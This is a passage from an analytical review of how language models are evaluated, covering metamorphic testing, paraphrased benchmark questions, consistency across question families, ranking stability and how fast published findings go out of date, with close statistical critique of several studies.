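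They found that the variants contain somewhat larger numbers than the originals, so part of the drop may come from harder arithmetic. When they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the drop remained significant for only four of the eight models. But losing significance is a poor measure of how much of the drop the larger numbers explain. For Gemma 2B, changing the names and numbers multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.42 before the adjustment and by 0.49 after it. The effect shrank only slightly, but its p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081, past the threshold for significance.

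Rerunning the benchmark also exposed a likely mistake. The original paper reports that Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 50% to 25.6%, one of the largest drops in its table. It lists the same variant accuracy and standard deviation for the instruction-trained version of Gemma 7B, although that model's original accuracy was only 33%. Długosz and colleagues measured 47.7% for Gemma 7B and 22.8% for the instruction-trained version. They suggest that differences in model versions explain many of the discrepancies between the two studies, but in this case someone probably copied a figure into the wrong row.

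### What a small hand-built set can establish

A single pair of questions can be enough to show that a failure exists. If the two questions clearly mean the same thing and the model repeatedly answers one correctly and the other incorrectly, it doesn't answer that question reliably in every wording. This may be all the evidence a programmer looking for faults needs.

One violation gives very little information about how common such failures are. If a tester finds one in 30 randomly chosen pairs, the observed rate is 3.3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%, or from about one pair in a thousand to one in six.

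Small test sets can still detect very large effects, but they can't measure their size precisely. If a model loses 12 answers in 30 pairs and gains none, McNemar's p-value is 0.0005, so the drop is almost certainly real, but the confidence interval for its size runs from about 22 to 58 points. With only 100 source items, phi-2's drop in accuracy remained significant after correction for 20 models because it was 20 points.

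These intervals all assume that the tester chose the source items at random from the benchmark and wrote the perturbations without knowing which ones the model would fail. Hand-built sets often break both assumptions, and the violation rate then depends partly on the writers' skill at finding weaknesses. Writing more items in the same way would narrow the interval, but the rate it estimates would still depend on that skill.

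## Metamorphic checks and labelled answers on the same items

A metamorphic test doesn't need labels, but running one on labelled items shows which errors each kind of check finds and misses. Cho and colleagues did this with three models and about 4,000 items, 1,000 from each of four datasets: SQuAD2 (questions about a passage), SNLI (natural language inference), SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) and Re-DocRED (relation extraction, or naming the relation between two people or things in a text).

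They applied 36 relations from their catalogue, each to the tasks it suited, which made 108 combinations of relation and task. Each test group contained a source item and the item or items derived from it. For inference and question answering, they changed the first part of the input, the second, or both, so one source item could produce three groups under the same relation. The paper's text gives 561,267 groups, while its tables add up to 549,548, a gap too small to affect the results. Each source item appears in about 45 groups per model, so the groups are far from independent.

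How Cho and colleagues compared answers depended on the task. For inference, a program can match the three possible labels exactly. For sentiment, the models gave scores, which were allowed to differ by 0.1. Answers in the other two tasks were free text, so a small language model rated their similarity. A rating of 0.8 or more counted as the same answer, and 0.4 or less as a different one. The researchers chose thresholds that kept 75% of the genuine violations in a trial sample, accepting that they would miss the rest. In *From Untestable to Testable*, a column looking back on the study he co-wrote, Terragni (2026) acknowledges that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle".

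The models violated the relations in 18% of groups on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%), followed by Llama 3.1 (18%) and Hermes 2 (21%). Violation rates varied much more between relations, from 0% to 80%. Two inference relations produced almost no violations because they only forbid "contradiction", which leaves two acceptable labels. The 80% rate came from swapping two entities whose connection works in one direction. A model that has described Charles I as the father of Charles II must describe Charles II as the son of Charles I when the order is reversed. The models usually failed to make such a change.

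### Four combinations of results

Cho and colleagues also marked each source answer against its label. The table shows their approximate averages, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The 11% is the main argument for metamorphic testing. In these groups, ordinary scoring would have recorded a correct answer, but a second version of the item exposed an inconsistency without anyone having to write a label.

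In 27% of groups, the model's source answer was wrong but its answers to the two versions still satisfied the relation, often because it made a similar mistake twice. This is the main argument against using metamorphic testing alone. Source answers were wrong in 37% of all groups, so a developer without labels would have had no warning of nearly three-quarters of these errors.

Relation extraction inflates the 27%. Re-DocRED can list several correct relations for the same pair, and the researchers randomly kept one of them as the label. The models matched that label only 13% of the time, but some of their "wrong" answers were probably among the discarded correct relations. The next table separates the tasks. Its last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published figures.

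| Task | Holds, source right | Holds, source wrong | Broken, source right | Broken, source wrong | Violation rate if source right | Violation rate if source wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67% | 21% | 9% | 3% | 12% | 13% |
| Inference | 59% | 23% | 13% | 6% | 18% | 21% |
| Sentiment | 59% | 13% | 22% | 5% | 27% | 28% |
| Relation extraction | 9% | 57% | 4% | 30% | 31% | 34% |

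Within each task, violations were almost as common when the source answer was right as when it was wrong. In the combined figures, violations were more common after a wrong source answer (27% against 17%), mostly because relation extraction had both the most violations and the most answers marked wrong.

Cho and colleagues propose running a metamorphic test on unlabelled items and having people label only the ones that fail. Labelling only the source answers of those items would find few more errors than labelling a random sample. In question answering, about 25% of the source answers in failing groups were wrong, compared with 24% overall. To find more errors, the labellers would also have to mark the answers to the perturbed items.

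### What the labels did not cover

The two checks didn't have equal chances to find errors, because the labels covered only the source answers. Cho and colleagues warn that the results of the two checks aren't directly comparable. Equivalence relations leave the label unchanged, so a tester with labels could have marked both answers and caught the genuine errors behind the 11% without comparing the answers. Much of the benefit came from asking for a second answer. A tester needs the relation when neither item has a label.

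Without the missing marks, readers also can't calculate the net drop. For paraphrases, the source answer was right in 69% of groups, and in 59% it was right and the relation held. In another 7%, the source answer was wrong and the relation was broken, so the paraphrase might have received the right answer. If every reported violation was genuine, accuracy on the paraphrases was between 59% and 66%, a net drop of 3 to 10 percentage points.

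### The hand audit

To find out how many violations were real faults, three of the researchers examined a sample by hand, drawing three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation. The paper gives the sample size as 967 in its account of the audit but 937 in its introduction. Three from each of the 324 combinations would have made 972, but a slight shortfall is expected because a few relations were hardly ever violated.

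The researchers judged 62% of the sampled violations to be real faults. They divided the cases among themselves, and the paper doesn't report how often two of them would agree on the same case. They also saw the model's answers while deciding whether the change to the item was fair.

Faulty perturbations were the most common cause of false alarms, and the other causes varied by task. Comparing answers caused no errors in inference and few in sentiment analysis. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the similarity score didn't recognise that two answers both meant "unknown". In relation extraction, 24% occurred because the model gave two different but correct answers, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the metamorphic relation and task, according to Cho and colleagues'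 paper on their testing tool.

The audit doesn't justify multiplying the 11% by 62% to conclude that in about 7% of all groups, metamorphic testing found a real fault that a correct source answer had hidden. One reason is that the audit gave every combination equal weight. Suppose one relation is broken in 400 of 1,000 groups and 90% of those violations are real, while another is broken in only 20 of 1,000 and 30% are real. A sample with equal numbers from each would suggest that 60% of violations are real, but the true share is 366 of 420, or 87%. If the percentages were reversed, the sample would overstate the share that are real.

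The published results also don't show how many false alarms came from groups with a right source answer. False alarms may well be more common in these groups, because a model that answers both items correctly will appear to violate the relation if a faulty perturbation changes the correct answer when it should stay the same, or leaves it the same when it should change. For example, removing "violin" from the premise about the woman in the station still leaves it unclear whether she is going to a concert, so a model that answers "neutral" both times is right, but the relation for removed keywords counts this as a violation. In 35% of that relation's groups, the source answer was right and the relation was violated, one of the highest shares for any relation.

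To get a corrected figure, a tester would have to audit the groups with right source answers separately and weight each combination by its number of violations. Three cases are too few to estimate a combination's rate, but they can contribute to a weighted average.

### Running the failures again

Because the models' answers can vary between runs, Cho and colleagues reran the 99,099 groups that had failed nine more times each. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. They concluded that the violations were reliable and that randomness was not a major concern.

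The 62% is weaker evidence than it looks. Every group in the re-runs had already failed once, so it needed only five more failures in nine runs to reach six out of ten. If each group had a 50% chance of failing each run, about half would reach six by chance. The 28% is much more convincing, because only about one group in 512 would fail all nine further runs by chance. Those groups must include many in which the change to the item consistently altered the answer, although some of the changes were faulty.

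One of the 36 relations directly tests randomness by sending the model the same input twice and requiring the same answer. The models violated it in 10% of 11,206 groups. Inserting a word produced violations in 17% of 11,216 groups from the same four tasks, so more than half of that rate could appear without any change in wording. Capitalising text also had a violation rate of 10%, but its groups contained a smaller share of relation extraction, the task with the most violations, so this rate isn't strictly comparable with the rate for repeated inputs.

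The researchers don't use this result when they discuss randomness, but it suggests that randomness is a minor concern only for some purposes. If they repeated the experiment, the average violation rate would probably be similar, because with so many groups, those that stopped failing would be replaced by others that had passed the first time. But the list of failing items would change considerably, and so would the explanation for many of the failures. A tester measuring sensitivity to wording should subtract the violation rate for unchanged items, or at least report it.

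The re-runs also confirm that the audit sample didn't represent all the violations. Among the audited cases, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. Any mixture of the two would have a rate between 21% and 23%, but the rate among all violations was 28%.

Terragni recommends that developers rerun such tests whenever the model or its prompt changes and check whether the violation rate changes. Detecting a change requires less precision than estimating the number of faults, because some false alarms will be the same before and after. But a new model that phrases its answers less uniformly could raise the violation rate without making more mistakes.

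All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. Cho and colleagues also suspected that the models had trained on some of the datasets, because the models sometimes responded surprisingly well to badly garbled text. If so, they would do worse on items they had never seen. The relationship between the two checks depends less on the model, but a study of newer models found a different pattern.

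### Logic problems with two labels

*LGMT* tested six newer models on problems that ask whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. The problems came from three datasets that give each one in both English and first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "for all" and "there exists". A program rewrote the formula using one of 20 rules that preserve its logical meaning, and a language model translated the result back into English. This produced 76,298 possible test groups, from which the researchers sampled 3,091.

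The researchers could mark both answers because both items in a group should have the same label. The table uses their names for the first three measures. The column for broken relations with a wrong source answer is calculated from their other figures.

| Model | Static accuracy (source right) | Consistent accuracy (both right) | Hidden defect rate (broken, source right) | Broken, source wrong | Holds, source wrong |
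|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 16.5% | 10.3% | 16.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | 61.0% | 12.6% | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 65.4% | 52.4% | 13.0% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9% | 55.7% | 14.3% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 56.2% | 13.2% | 8.9% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4% | 56.7% | 15.7% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 were almost level on the source items, but Claude was 4 points ahead when both answers had to be right. DeepSeek Reasoner's lead over o4-mini shrank from 3 points to half a point. Reporting only accuracy on the source items would have hidden both changes.

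The metamorphic check was also more useful for finding wrong source answers than in Cho and colleagues' study. The models violated the relation in 29% to 50% of groups with a wrong source answer, compared with 17% to 23% of those with a right one, possibly because each problem has a single correct answer out of three, which leaves less room for errors in the labels and in comparing answers. But the check still missed 50% to 71% of the wrong source answers.

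The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but this wasn't possible for the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner. DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest violation rate, and without repeated runs on unchanged items, we can't tell how much of that was due to chance.

Many of the changes were also larger than ordinary rewording. Rearranging or repeating premises led to violations in 16% of groups, compared with 34% for changing the conclusion and 33% for replacing meaningful names with symbols. One change to a conclusion added "or five times five equals one" to "TikTok has chat features or video features", which doesn't affect the logic but is something few people would write. Replacing names with symbols could turn an English sentence into a statement that anything with property "Pre6" lacks a certain relation to something else.

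### A false alarm in the logic study

*LGMT* reports that 1.38% of violations were false alarms, far below the 38% in Cho and colleagues' audit. The researchers sampled 360 violations and had GPT-5.4 check whether each rewritten problem matched its formula. It flagged 54, which they checked by hand. They found four faulty translations and one answer their program had misread. Since nobody checked the other 306 by hand, the true rate could be higher.

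The paper's own example of a failure illustrates a more serious gap in the audit. In the source item, one premise is that a text summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms". Together with the other premises, this implies that the summarisation model was trained with supervised learning, and the tested model correctly answered "true". After the names were replaced with symbols, the tested model changed its answer to "unknown", on the grounds that the premises didn't guarantee that the thing described in the conclusion existed. The researchers present this as evidence that the tested model relied on familiar words.

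However, the second answer is correct. In the rewritten version, the premise about training is conditional. *If* the summarisation model has a certain relation to something, then that thing has property "Pre1". No premise establishes that the model has this relation to anything. If it has the relation to nothing, all the premises can be true while the conclusion, which begins "There exists at least one x", is false. In the English original, the summarisation model had been trained with some algorithm, but the formula lost that information.

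The audit would not have caught this error because it compared the rewritten English with the formula, and these agree. The mismatch is between the formula and the original English. This example shows that formal equivalence rules don't guarantee equivalent questions when the first translation into logic is inaccurate, though one example can't show how common such mismatches are.

### Two hundred film reviews

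In a much smaller study, *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) applied four hand-defined relations to about 200 short reviews. They tested one model, a version of DistilBERT trained on SST-2, which classified each review as positive or negative. Three relations required the same answer, and the fourth, negation, required the opposite one.

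| Change | Result required | Relation satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Same | 100% |
| Typo | Same | 98.5% |
| Word order | Same | 96.5% |
| Negation | Opposite | 28.5% |

If there were exactly 200 reviews, these percentages would mean no violations for synonyms, 3 for typos and 7 for word order. Even the perfect score for synonyms is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.5%. The difference between typos and word order could easily be due to chance, yet Karanam and Bhargav describe typos as more damaging.

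Negation had by far the largest effect, but part of it probably comes from flaws in the perturbed items. One rule put "not" at the start of a review, producing "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", which has no clear sentiment. Nobody appears to have audited the items.

The scoring may also be wrong. The paper gives two negated reviews as examples of violations, but in both the model changed its answer from negative to positive, as the relation required. If the program that calculated the results had the same error, the model changed its answer in 71.5% of cases instead of 28.5%.

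Karanam and Bhargav argue that high accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, but they report no accuracy for their own 200 reviews, which came with labels. Accuracy would have been useful because some typos may have corrected the model's answer. One review says that two actors "make inspiring efforts to breathe life into the disjointed, haphazard script". The model classified it as positive, then as negative when "breathe" was missing a letter. Most readers would call the review negative, so the typo probably turned a wrong answer into a right one. The same probably happened in the other typo violation that the paper prints, about a satire whose ambitions exceed its abilities.

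## Benchmark scores after questions are reworded

Two research groups have reworded well-known benchmarks on a large scale and compared models' scores before and after. A third, at Google DeepMind, has built a benchmark in which every question has close variants. The results support different conclusions about bias (whether the original wording is easier), instability (whether rewording changes which questions a model gets right) and rankings.

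### Writing and checking the paraphrases

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, by four researchers at the University of Udine, tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The benchmarks were MMLU, three science tests, a reading test made from school English exams, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the models answered the original and every paraphrase, with the same answer options in the same order. The researchers took the answer to which each model assigned the highest probability, so random sampling could not change it.

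Faghih and colleagues used only about 2,800 questions and 13 models, but the models answered in free text and the paraphrases went through several checks. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the rest kept the original meaning, and an inference model tested whether each version entailed the other. Five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing.

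In the Udine study, nobody compared the paraphrases with the original questions. The researchers instead used the models' answers to argue that the paraphrases were good. They noted that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew, but this would have happened with faulty paraphrases too. They also noted that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. This suggests that the two were about equally difficult, but their accuracies could still have matched if each had changed the meaning of 5% of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that the paraphrases need further validation, including manual checks.

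Two of the instructions to GPT-4o mini could have led to faulty paraphrases. One was to avoid negations. "Which of these is not a mammal?" is hard to paraphrase without a negation, and dropping the "not" would change the answer. The other was to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". Some HellaSwag texts stop in mid-sentence, and if a paraphrase finishes the sentence, the correct continuation may no longer fit. The paper doesn't report how often either problem occurred.

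### The drop in average accuracy

On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models in the Udine study scored lower on the reworded questions, 5 scored about the same and 1 scored higher. The other six may be the six models that seem to have chosen the same option number almost every time, since rewording can't change the score of a model that does this. If so, every model that responded to the content of the questions did worse after rewording.

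The size of the drop is harder to determine. The researchers created 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing one of six wordings for each question. They counted a model's original score as unaffected only if it fell within the middle half of the 1,000 scores. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so that range is very narrow. Suppose a model answers a fifth of the questions correctly in half of their wordings, and its results on the rest never change. The middle half of its scores would then lie within about 0.13 percentage points of the average, so a drop of a quarter of a point would count as worse. The six wordings included the original, which slightly reduces the measured effect.

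The paper reports an average accuracy of 54% on paraphrased questions but doesn't give the average drop from the original wording. Accuracy on the original questions averages about 59% if each benchmark counts equally and about 55% if each question does. The paper doesn't specify which kind of average the 54% is, so the drop could be around 5 points or around 1.

Faghih and colleagues give exact figures. The table shows how much the average accuracy over all wordings differed from the original accuracy, and the share of paraphrases that the annotators didn't accept as equivalent. That share assumes, as the paper implies, that the annotators saw only paraphrases that had passed the automatic checks.

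| Dataset | Paraphrases not accepted | Change in accuracy, 13 models | Change for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 3.1% | −2.4 to +0.1 | −0.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 2.0% | −3.9 to +2.9 | −2.6 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 7.6% | −6.4 to −3.3 | −4.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 5.4% | −7.3 to +3.2 | −3.9 |

Most scores changed by 0 to 5 points. On TruthfulQA, five of the 13 models did better after rewording, so there is no sign that its original wording is generally easier. GSM8K is the only dataset on which every model did worse.

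The size of GPT-4.1's apparent drop on GSM8K depends on how accuracy is measured. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7% when averaged over all the wordings, but only to 93.6% by majority vote. The published rates imply that, out of 970 questions, it got about 679 right and 34 wrong in every wording. It answered the other 257 correctly in some wordings but not others, averaging about three-quarters correct.

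Most of the drop doesn't show up in the majority vote because the vote was right on about 229 of the 257 mixed questions. Someone who asks a question once, in their own words, gets only one answer, so the average better reflects what users would experience.

(A second table in the paper says that GPT-4.1 got 87.2% of the questions right in every wording, and not 70.0% as in the calculation above. This is incompatible with the other figures. It would leave only 6.4% of questions on which the majority was right but some wordings failed. Fewer than half the wordings of such a question can fail, so these failures could lower average accuracy from 93.6% to 90.4% at most, yet the average was 89.7%.)

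Faulty paraphrases could account for the whole 4.3-point drop, since the annotators rejected 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases. If each rejected paraphrase had a different correct answer from the original question, a model that answered it correctly would be marked wrong, which could lower the score of a model as accurate as GPT-4.1 by about 7 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because a paraphrase can fail to ask "the exact same thing" and still have the same answer.

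The similar size of the drop across models also points to faulty paraphrases. Original accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 63% to 95%, and the stronger models changed far fewer of their majority answers, yet nearly all the models lost between 4 and 6.5 points on average. Letting the six Qwen 3 models reason at length before answering made little difference, since they still lost 4.3 to 5.6 points. Stronger models should lose less if the cause is trouble with unfamiliar phrasing, whereas questions that no longer match their answers would hurt strong and weak models alike.

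Faghih and colleagues repeated part of their analysis, keeping a GSM8K paraphrase only if a second model, GPT-5 or GPT-5.4 mini, also accepted it. Agreement with the annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions didn't change. However, the figures they give for the re-check are based on majority votes, and one or two bad paraphrases have little effect on a majority vote. They show average accuracy only in a plot, so the re-check doesn't show how much of the 4.3 points was due to faulty paraphrases.

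Both studies found that models usually score somewhat higher on the original wording, a difference that bias would produce. Neither shows that the paraphrases were as good as the originals. Any advantage models get from the original wording, for instance from having memorised it, was mostly no more than a few points in these tests and may have been close to zero on GSM8K.

### Questions whose answers change

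The evidence for instability is better, although the most striking figures exaggerate it for strong models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that the average model gave more than one answer across rewordings for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. It gave three different answers for 2% to 5% of questions and chose all four options for fewer than 1%. Excluding the six models that hardly ever changed their answer would raise the 15% to 30% range to roughly 18% to 36%.

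These figures include every question for which a model chose a different option on at least one of the five paraphrases, even if it switched from one wrong answer to another. So one faulty paraphrase is enough to include a question. Nobody checked the paraphrases, so it isn't clear how many of the changes were due to the models rather than to faulty paraphrases.

Faghih and colleagues report that rewording changed whether a model's majority answer was correct on up to 23% of questions. The highest rate was for their smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, on MATH-500. Its majority answer changed from correct to incorrect on 18 of 129 questions and from incorrect to correct on 12. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the 23% rate is about 16% to 31%.

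The paper also reports that up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained both right and wrong answers, but this figure appears to be too low. The more detailed rates in the paper imply that Qwen-3 0.6B gave both right and wrong answers to about 65% of the GSM8K questions. The column containing the 47% also lists 15.05% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, although that model gave both right and wrong answers to 257 questions, or 26.5% of the total.

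Faulty paraphrases affect this measure even more than they affect average accuracy. GSM8K questions had an average of 8.4 paraphrases each. If 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty, and the faults were scattered at random, the chance that a question had no faulty paraphrase would be

0.924^8.4 = 0.51

About half the questions would then have at least one faulty paraphrase. A perfect model could therefore seem to contradict itself on many questions, and GPT-4.1's strict accuracy of 70.0% may reflect the quality of the paraphrases as much as the model's ability. The stricter GPT-5 check left 7.3 paraphrases per question with a fault rate of about 2.3%, so about 16% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

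The mismatch rate, which compares the original result with the majority result, is less sensitive to faulty paraphrases because a single one rarely changes the majority. The table shows how this rate changed on GSM8K when GPT-5 also had to accept each paraphrase.

| Model | Mismatch rate, original checks | Mismatch rate, with GPT-5 check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
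| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% |

The stricter check made almost no difference for the three weakest models in the table, so the paraphrases probably don't explain their instability. For the three strongest, it removed between about a quarter and a half of the mismatches. The numbers are small (GPT-4.1 went from about 30 mismatched questions to about 19), but they suggest that the test causes a larger share of the apparent failures in better models.

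GPT-4.1 was less stable on TruthfulQA, where the annotators rejected only 2% of the paraphrases. Rewording changed whether its majority answer was correct on 31 of 405 questions (7.7%), with 18 becoming wrong and 13 becoming right. The marking may explain some of these changes. TruthfulQA answers are free text, and four language models judged whether each one was correct. Faghih and colleagues accepted a label only if at least three of the four agreed, including both GPT models. This requirement probably explains why their results for GPT-4.1 cover only 405 of the 511 questions.

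It's unclear whether reasoning makes answers more consistent. The Udine researchers also had models write out five chains of reasoning for each question, then chose the answer by vote. For most of the models that could do this reliably, accuracy rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more consistent on average over the four datasets, but made four of the six models less consistent on SimpleQA. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it hasn't learned them.

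The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But a tester shouldn't assume that a reasoning model is stable.

Neither study reports asking the unchanged questions again. Both removed random sampling, which should make that unnecessary, but commercial models can still vary slightly between runs. The instability among the weaker models is too large to dismiss as variation between runs. For GPT-4.1, rewording seems to change whether the majority answer is correct on about 2% to 9% of questions, depending on the subject.

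### Families of easy questions

The third study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), measures how consistently models succeed at tasks that most people find easy. Its benchmark has 544 prompts, some with images, in 136 families of four related prompts. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The researchers tested 18 models from leading companies. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. But when a model had to succeed consistently on a whole family, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

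The researchers call this second score family pass^4, after the measure of repeated success from τ-bench, and describe it as covering both repeated runs and related variants. What a score of 85.8% means depends on how many answers have to be right. The simplest reading is one answer to each of the four prompts. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right in

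0.97⁴ = 0.885

or 88.5% of families. That is close to 85.8%, which would suggest that the lower score is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

If both scores come from the same attempts, the published figures show that the family score must depend on more than four answers per family, presumably four attempts at each of the four prompts, or 16 in all. With only one answer per prompt, a model with 96% accuracy would fail at most 16% of families, which would happen if every error fell in a different family. It would therefore score at least 84%, or 82% if its accuracy was rounded up from 95.5%, but one of the top five models scored 80.5%.

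If its answers were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is much higher, at 85.8%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. The top models are more dependable on most of these tasks than their single-attempt accuracy suggests, and much less dependable on a few.

The gap between 97% and 85.8% doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. Repeating the same prompt four times can also expose occasional errors. The prompts in a family aren't paraphrases either. Google's announcement, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, calls them "slight variations" of a task. For example, a variant of the neon-sign question might ask about the second letter, which would change the answer. A model can therefore get one variant right and another wrong without contradicting itself. Many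 of the failures may also come from misreading an image, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

How Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts also affects the scores. They built each family from a seed prompt, which qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A prompt that each model answered correctly 95% of the time would have a 64% chance of qualifying (1 − 0.95²⁰). The researchers also required that a failure on the seed seem absurd for such a capable model, a criterion they call "Shock Value".

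This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it means the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. The benchmark does show that models which can solve all of these families, given several attempts, still sometimes fail some of them.

### The order of the models

To compare rankings before and after rewording, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* uses Kendall's τ, which is based on pairs of models:

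τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means as many pairs are reversed as stay in order. On all six benchmarks, τ was above 0.9.

That value is high, but it doesn't show that the order of the best models is reliable. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, and τ is 0.90 when 28 of them are reversed. Eight models form 28 pairs, so τ would be 0.90 even if the top eight appeared in reverse order, provided every other pair kept its order. The Udine models averaged from 24% to 87% on the original questions. Rewording is unlikely to reverse the order of two models that are 30 points apart, but it could more easily change the order of the top five, which were about a point apart.

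Faghih and colleagues don't report τ, but their published accuracies for 13 models on GSM8K give a value of about 0.83, with six of the 78 pairs of models changing order and one tied. Five of the six reversals are among the top five models, whose original accuracies were all between 94.0% and 94.9%. GPT-4.1 moved from joint fourth place to first. Differences of less than a point on about 970 questions are well within the margin of error, so the original order of these five models was not reliable. The other reversal was between two lower-ranked models that were 0.2 points apart.

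Consistency measures can distinguish models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy. GPT-4.1 was only 0.8 points ahead of Qwen-3 8B on the original GSM8K questions, but 7.7 points ahead on strict accuracy. Faulty paraphrases probably lowered both strict scores, but they are less likely to explain the gap because both models answered the same paraphrases. In *Humanity's First Exam*, five models scored within about 2 points of each other on single attempts but up to 12 points apart on whole families. But with only 136 families, each whole-family score has a margin of error of about ±6 points.

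Paraphrasing the questions leaves a ranking mostly intact when the models differ widely in ability. The order may not hold for models a point or two apart, which are the ones people usually want to compare. Rankings may also be less stable under other changes in wording, since the rank correlations in *Brittlebench* fell as low as 0.63.

### How far the results carry over to newer models

All the models in the two paraphrase studies date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly such results go out of date. They reran the original tests for 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in the size of the effect across model release dates and estimated its size at the end of September 2026. They counted a finding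 as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect was left.

| Verdict | Number of findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

The findings that no longer hold were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text and giving up a correct answer when challenged. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references that ChatGPT gave for short literature reviews were fake, whereas the recent models rarely invent any. The findings that persisted or strengthened were mostly about preferences and judgement, such as models' tendency to favour their own writing when judging.

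The study has weaknesses. Widely cited findings are often striking, and some of the original effects may have been overestimated, which would make them appear to fade when someone repeats the test. A finding can also count as expired while the effect remains strong in particular models. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The same report quotes a medical AI researcher, Maxim Topaz, who points out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones. Expired findings may still describe those old models.

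Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, partly blames slow publication. He cites a paper from April 2026 that compared students with "generative AI" but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The Udine study is open to the same objection, since its models all date from 2024 or earlier. Its figure of "15% to 30% of questions" describes those models and may not hold for language models in general.

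None of the findings above concerns paraphrased benchmark questions, so their percentages are only a rough guide to how these results will change with newer models. Instability looks more like a failure of ability than a preference, which suggests that it will shrink. Larger models seem to be more stable. On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 4.1% for the largest. Google reports significant progress on *Humanity's First Exam* over six months. But instability hasn't disappeared on harder problems. GPT-5.2, which is much newer than GPT-4.1, still broke more than a quarter of the relations in *LGMT*.

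Easy benchmarks can also hide instability. If a model scores 98% on both the original and reworded questions, at most 2% of its answers can have changed from right to wrong and at most 2% from wrong to right, so at most 4% can have flipped. A low flip rate on GSM8K therefore doesn't show that a current model would be stable on harder questions.

The evidence for bias was weak even for the models tested, and there is no good reason to subtract 4 or 5 points from a new model's score to correct for it. Newer models may have been trained on more of the benchmark questions, which would increase the advantage of the original wording, or they may handle unfamiliar phrasing better, which would reduce it.

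The finding that rankings hardly change depends more on how widely the tested models differ in ability than on their generation. It should hold for a new group with an equally wide spread, but it is weak evidence about a leaderboard on which the best models differ by a point.

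## Finding the cause of a drop

Suppose a model scores 88% on a benchmark and 80% after someone rewords the questions. The rewording may have caused all of the 8-point drop or none of it. The model may answer differently each time, the marking program may misread some answers, the two scores may come from different setups, or some of the rewordings may be faulty. Even if the new wording did lower the score, it may be harder to understand, or the model may have memorised the old wording. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs controls, which are extra measurements that each change or remove one suspected cause.

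### Asking the unchanged question again

The first control is to repeat the original wording as many times as there are wordings in the test. If each question has five paraphrases, the model answers the original six times. The tester then compares how often the model switches between right and wrong answers across the six runs with how often it does so across the six wordings.

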